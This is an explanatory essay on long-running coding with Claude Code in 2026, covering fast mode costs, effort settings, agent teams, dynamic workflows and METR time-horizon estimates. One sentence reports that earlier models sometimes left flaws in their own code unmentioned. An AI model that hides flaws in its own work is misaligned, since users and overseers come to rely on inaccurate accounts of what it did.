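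Goedecke argues that an agent's mistakes matter more than its speed, because users spend most of their time dealing with mistakes. He was objecting mainly to Spark, which was faster but less accurate. Claude's fast mode isn't less accurate, but the time users spend on mistakes still limits its value. If a programmer spends 40 minutes of an hour reviewing and correcting code, and 20 minutes waiting for the model to write it, fast mode can save at most 12 minutes, and a more accurate model could save more.

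A commenter in the launch-day thread suggested that speed could spare programmers from switching between several agents, which many do to fill the time while each one works. This is plausible for short turns, since a programmer may watch for 36 seconds but turn to another session if the wait is a minute. It is less plausible for long jobs. The faster agent in WorkOS's test still took more than 17 minutes, and few people would watch it for that long. None of these sources measured whether programmers switched sessions less often with fast mode on, so the benefit remains a reasonable guess.

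For the price of one session in fast mode, a programmer can currently run about two similar sessions at standard speed. Two sessions can produce more work in total if the tasks are independent, but the programmer has to follow both. Fast mode is the better purchase for someone with one problem to solve and limited attention. It was much harder to justify at February's prices, when one fast session cost as much as six standard ones.

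## How did long-running coding work change?

By late 2026, a programmer with a long coding task could choose how many agents worked on it, how much effort each used and how fast each generated output. These choices affect one another, and so do their costs.

### One job, three controls

Suppose a shop wants to move its software from one payment company to another. The design comes first because decisions such as how to refund old orders affect all the later code. Splitting the design work among agents would help little, so the user works in a single session at xhigh effort.

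After that, the lead can start teammates for the server code, the checkout page and the accounting reports, each in its own folder. Subagents at low effort can handle the routine work of finding every file that mentions the old payment company. If some payments fail on the day of the switch, the shop loses sales while the user waits for each answer, so fast mode is worth considering. Hard bugs may also justify higher effort.

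The order of these steps matters because teammates take the lead's effort level by default. If the lead is still at xhigh after the design stage, the whole team starts at xhigh. The user can lower the lead's effort before starting the team. A role definition can also set its own effort level, which applies to teammates that run inside the lead's program. For people running several sessions at once, Anthropic recommended high effort on Opus 4.7 to spend less.

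Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that effort also affects how many steps Claude takes before checking back with the user. An agent team at xhigh effort may therefore go further on a mistaken assumption before anyone notices.

In Claude Code, a teammate keeps the model and fast mode setting it starts with. The /model and /fast commands don't run while the user is viewing a teammate, because they would change the lead's settings. A user who wants speed only for the final debugging can start the team with fast mode off and turn it on for the lead later. But that conflicts with Anthropic's advice to turn on fast mode early, before there is a long conversation to reprocess. Opening a new session for the debugging avoids both the fixed settings and the reprocessing, but the user has to explain the background again.

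### What the combination costs

If one session costs $10 at standard speed, a team of a lead and four teammates that each use as much costs $50. With all five agents in fast mode, the team costs $300 at February's price of six times the standard rate, or $100 at Opus 5.5's price of twice the standard rate.

| Arrangement | Fast mode at 6 times the price | Fast mode at 2 times the price |
|---|---|---|
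| One agent, standard speed | $10 | $10 |
| One agent, fast | $60 | $20 |
| Five agents, standard speed | $50 | $50 |
| Five agents, only the lead fast | $100 | $60 |
| Five agents, all fast | $300 | $100 |
| Mixed settings | $50 | $42 |

In the last row, two of the teammates do routine work at low effort, which I assume halves their cost, and the lead uses fast mode only for the last fifth of its work.

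That mixture costs a sixth as much as the all-fast team at February's multiple. Switching the lead to fast mode late also adds a one-time charge for reprocessing its conversation, about $1.20 for 150,000 tokens on Opus 5.5. Tokens on Opus 5.5 are also cheaper, but the table uses $10 a session throughout to isolate the effect of the multiple.

The extra money buys little if nobody is waiting. If the team needs 45 minutes at standard speed and fast mode makes it 1.7 times as fast, as in the earlier example of a turn that was two-thirds writing, the job takes about 26 minutes. Each minute saved costs around $13.50 at the old price multiple and $2.70 at the new one. The user can still read only one agent's work at a time.

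### What Anthropic built next

Anthropic released dynamic workflows with Opus 4.8 in May. A workflow is a script that Claude writes to run many subagents, and Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes it as Claude building its own harness for the job. Claude decides the steps in advance and writes them into the script, whereas the lead in an agent team decides what to do next turn by turn.

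Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives the example of a script that searches a website's code for pages that lack a login check. The script first has one agent list the relevant files. It then starts an agent for each file and collects their findings. A longer script could have other agents try to disprove each finding. It could also repeat a round of fixes until the tests pass or two rounds bring no progress. The intermediate results stay in the script, so they don't fill the main session's context window.

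This suits work that repeats the same step many times, such as converting 500 files to another language. It suits the earlier dashboard example less well, because a workflow has to specify in advance how one agent's discovery, such as that prices are stored in cents, will reach another agent.

At launch, Anthropic advertised hundreds of parallel subagents in a session. By October, the default limit was 16 at a time, which users could raise to 256. A run can use up to 1,000 agents in total. Claude Code shows a warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents or looks likely to pass 1.5 million tokens, but it doesn't stop the run.

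Workflows also recover from interruptions better than teams, whose in-process teammates disappear when the user closes the session. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that an interrupted job "picks up where it left off". According to the documentation, however, the user has to return to the same session, because a new one starts the job from the beginning. And if a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails, a relaunch reuses A's result but runs the other three again, even if C and D had finished.

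Agent view is a screen for people who want to hand off several unrelated jobs. It lists the user's background sessions and shows which ones need an answer. Each session moves into its own copy of the project before editing, so sessions don't overwrite each other's work as agents in a team can. The user assigns work and compares results, as the lead does in a team.

With cross-session messaging, Claude can pass findings between sessions the user has started, including sessions on another computer or in the cloud. These sessions have no lead or shared task list. In the payment example, Claude could message the team's lead from the new session to ask about the design.

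| Tool | Who decides what happens next | How agents share results | Where they edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent team | The lead | Messages and a task list | One shared folder |
| Dynamic workflow | A script | Through the script | Separate copies if requested |
| Agent view | The user | Reports to the user | A separate copy for each session |
| Cross-session messaging | The user | Messages | Wherever each session is working |

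Task budgets, which Anthropic introduced in April, give a single agent an advisory token total to help it use its limited tokens well. Agent teams instead spread a job over several agents.

### Why did teams stay experimental?

Dynamic workflows began as a research preview in May and were available on every paid plan by October, although Pro subscribers had to turn them on. Agent teams came out almost four months before that preview but were still experimental and off by default. Anthropic has not explained the difference.

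The most likely reason is reliability. A team depends on several Claudes updating the list, staying out of each other's files and recognising when the job is finished. A script can order the work and collect the results without relying on the agents to remember to do so. It can also give agents separate copies of the code and reuse their saved results.

Anthropic was still adjusting the effort settings for agent teams in November, so it has not abandoned them. But it has made some of their most useful parts available outside teams. Subagents and separate sessions can now exchange messages, so fewer jobs need a full team. Jobs still need one when agents have to redivide the work as they learn more, and these jobs are also the hardest to make reliable.

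### How long does Claude work unattended?

The best public data on long-running coding work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026. Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

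All of that growth came before Opus 4.6, agent teams, adaptive thinking and fast mode. It was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause, and suggested that users were gaining trust and attempting more ambitious work while Claude Code improved. This is reasonable, but the models could still have had a large effect, because people may need weeks to discover what a new one can do.

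The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggested this might be because the number of users had doubled by mid-February and because people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, saw a rebound in the same data when Opus 4.6 came out. But Anthropic published the study only 13 days after that release, and all three features arrived in the same week as the model, so the rebound can't show which of them mattered.

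Turn length is also a poor test of these features. Anthropic notes that subagents can shorten turns by working in parallel, and fast mode should shorten them too. If both features worked perfectly, Claude might finish larger jobs in shorter turns.

The study has better evidence of how people supervise long jobs. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. In April, Anthropic similarly advised Opus 4.7 users to give Claude the whole task at the start, as they would with a capable engineer, instead of guiding it line by line.

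People interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Fast mode can help only with the slowness. Missing context is a bigger problem, and an agent team can make it worse because teammates start without the lead's conversation history.

Later figures measure how much people use Claude Code, but not how long it runs on its own. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

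Evidence on parallel work is mostly anecdotal. Vanik, for example, was running five or more sessions at once by March. Osmani says programmers were using tools such as Conductor and Gas Town to coordinate several agents before Anthropic released teams. This suggests that teams met an existing demand, but Anthropic does not appear to have published the share of sessions that use teams, workflows or fast mode.

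### What METR's estimates measure

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks, has each model attempt them, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

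In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimates as about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would have raised the figure from five hours to about six and a half between the two releases. Opus 4.6 may have been far ahead of that trend, but the interval also includes the on-trend figure.

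The estimate is so uncertain because METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would need. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR (2026) describes a time horizon as the amount of human labour, done in sequence, that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that Claude can work alone for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At six times human speed, Opus 4.5 would finish a five-hour task in 50 minutes, close to the longest turns in Anthropic's study. Anthropic saw the gap between METR's five hours and its own 42-minute figure as a sign that people give Claude less freedom than it can handle, though it acknowledged that the two measures aren't directly comparable. For the longest turns, the difference in speed between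 agents and people could explain most of that gap.

METR's method also leaves out most of what agent teams and fast mode offer. It treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them up. It also measures a task by how long it takes a person, so a model that writes faster doesn't make the task count as longer. An increase from five to 12 hours would therefore mainly reflect a better model, possibly helped by adaptive thinking, rather than the ability to run several Claudes at once.

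In November, METR published new evaluations in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). These added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Programmers using current models therefore have good reason to stay closely involved in the design stage of a long job, even if agents can do most of the coding.

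Real projects are also harder than METR's original tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting another index's scores into METR's units to make the projections. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so its estimates are a poor guide to how much of an ordinary working day Claude can take over.

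### Features or better models?

Better models explain most of the change in what a single agent can finish. Of the models Carlini tried on his compiler task, only Opus 4.6 produced a compiler that could compile Linux. Later models also became better at noticing their own mistakes, which matters more when nobody is supervising the work. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned.

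Newer models also reduce the need for some of these features. Opus 4.7 starts fewer subagents by default than Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's newer models gained less from subagents in tests by Lyu and colleagues. Opus 5.5 at standard speed roughly matches Opus 4.6 in fast mode.

The features changed how people can organise and pay for long-running coding work. A user can have agents work on several parts of a program at once, pay for faster responses, or let Claude decide which steps need thought. A better model alone would not have provided these choices, which can make a job quicker or more convenient even when a single agent could have finished it.

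The effect of adaptive thinking is the hardest to separate from that of the models, because newer Opus models have no other thinking mode. If a newer Opus model completes a longer task, it may be more capable, better at deciding when to think, or both. Public data can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference may not matter in practice to users of those models.

The effect of dynamic workflows is also hard to separate from that of Opus 4.8, because both came out on the same day. Anthropic said that together they could carry out changes across hundreds of thousands of lines of code, from the start of the work to the final merge. That doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 could have done the same with a workflow, or Opus 4.8 without one. But users can save a workflow's script and run it again with a different model, so they can at least see how much the model changes the result when the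 work is organised the same way.
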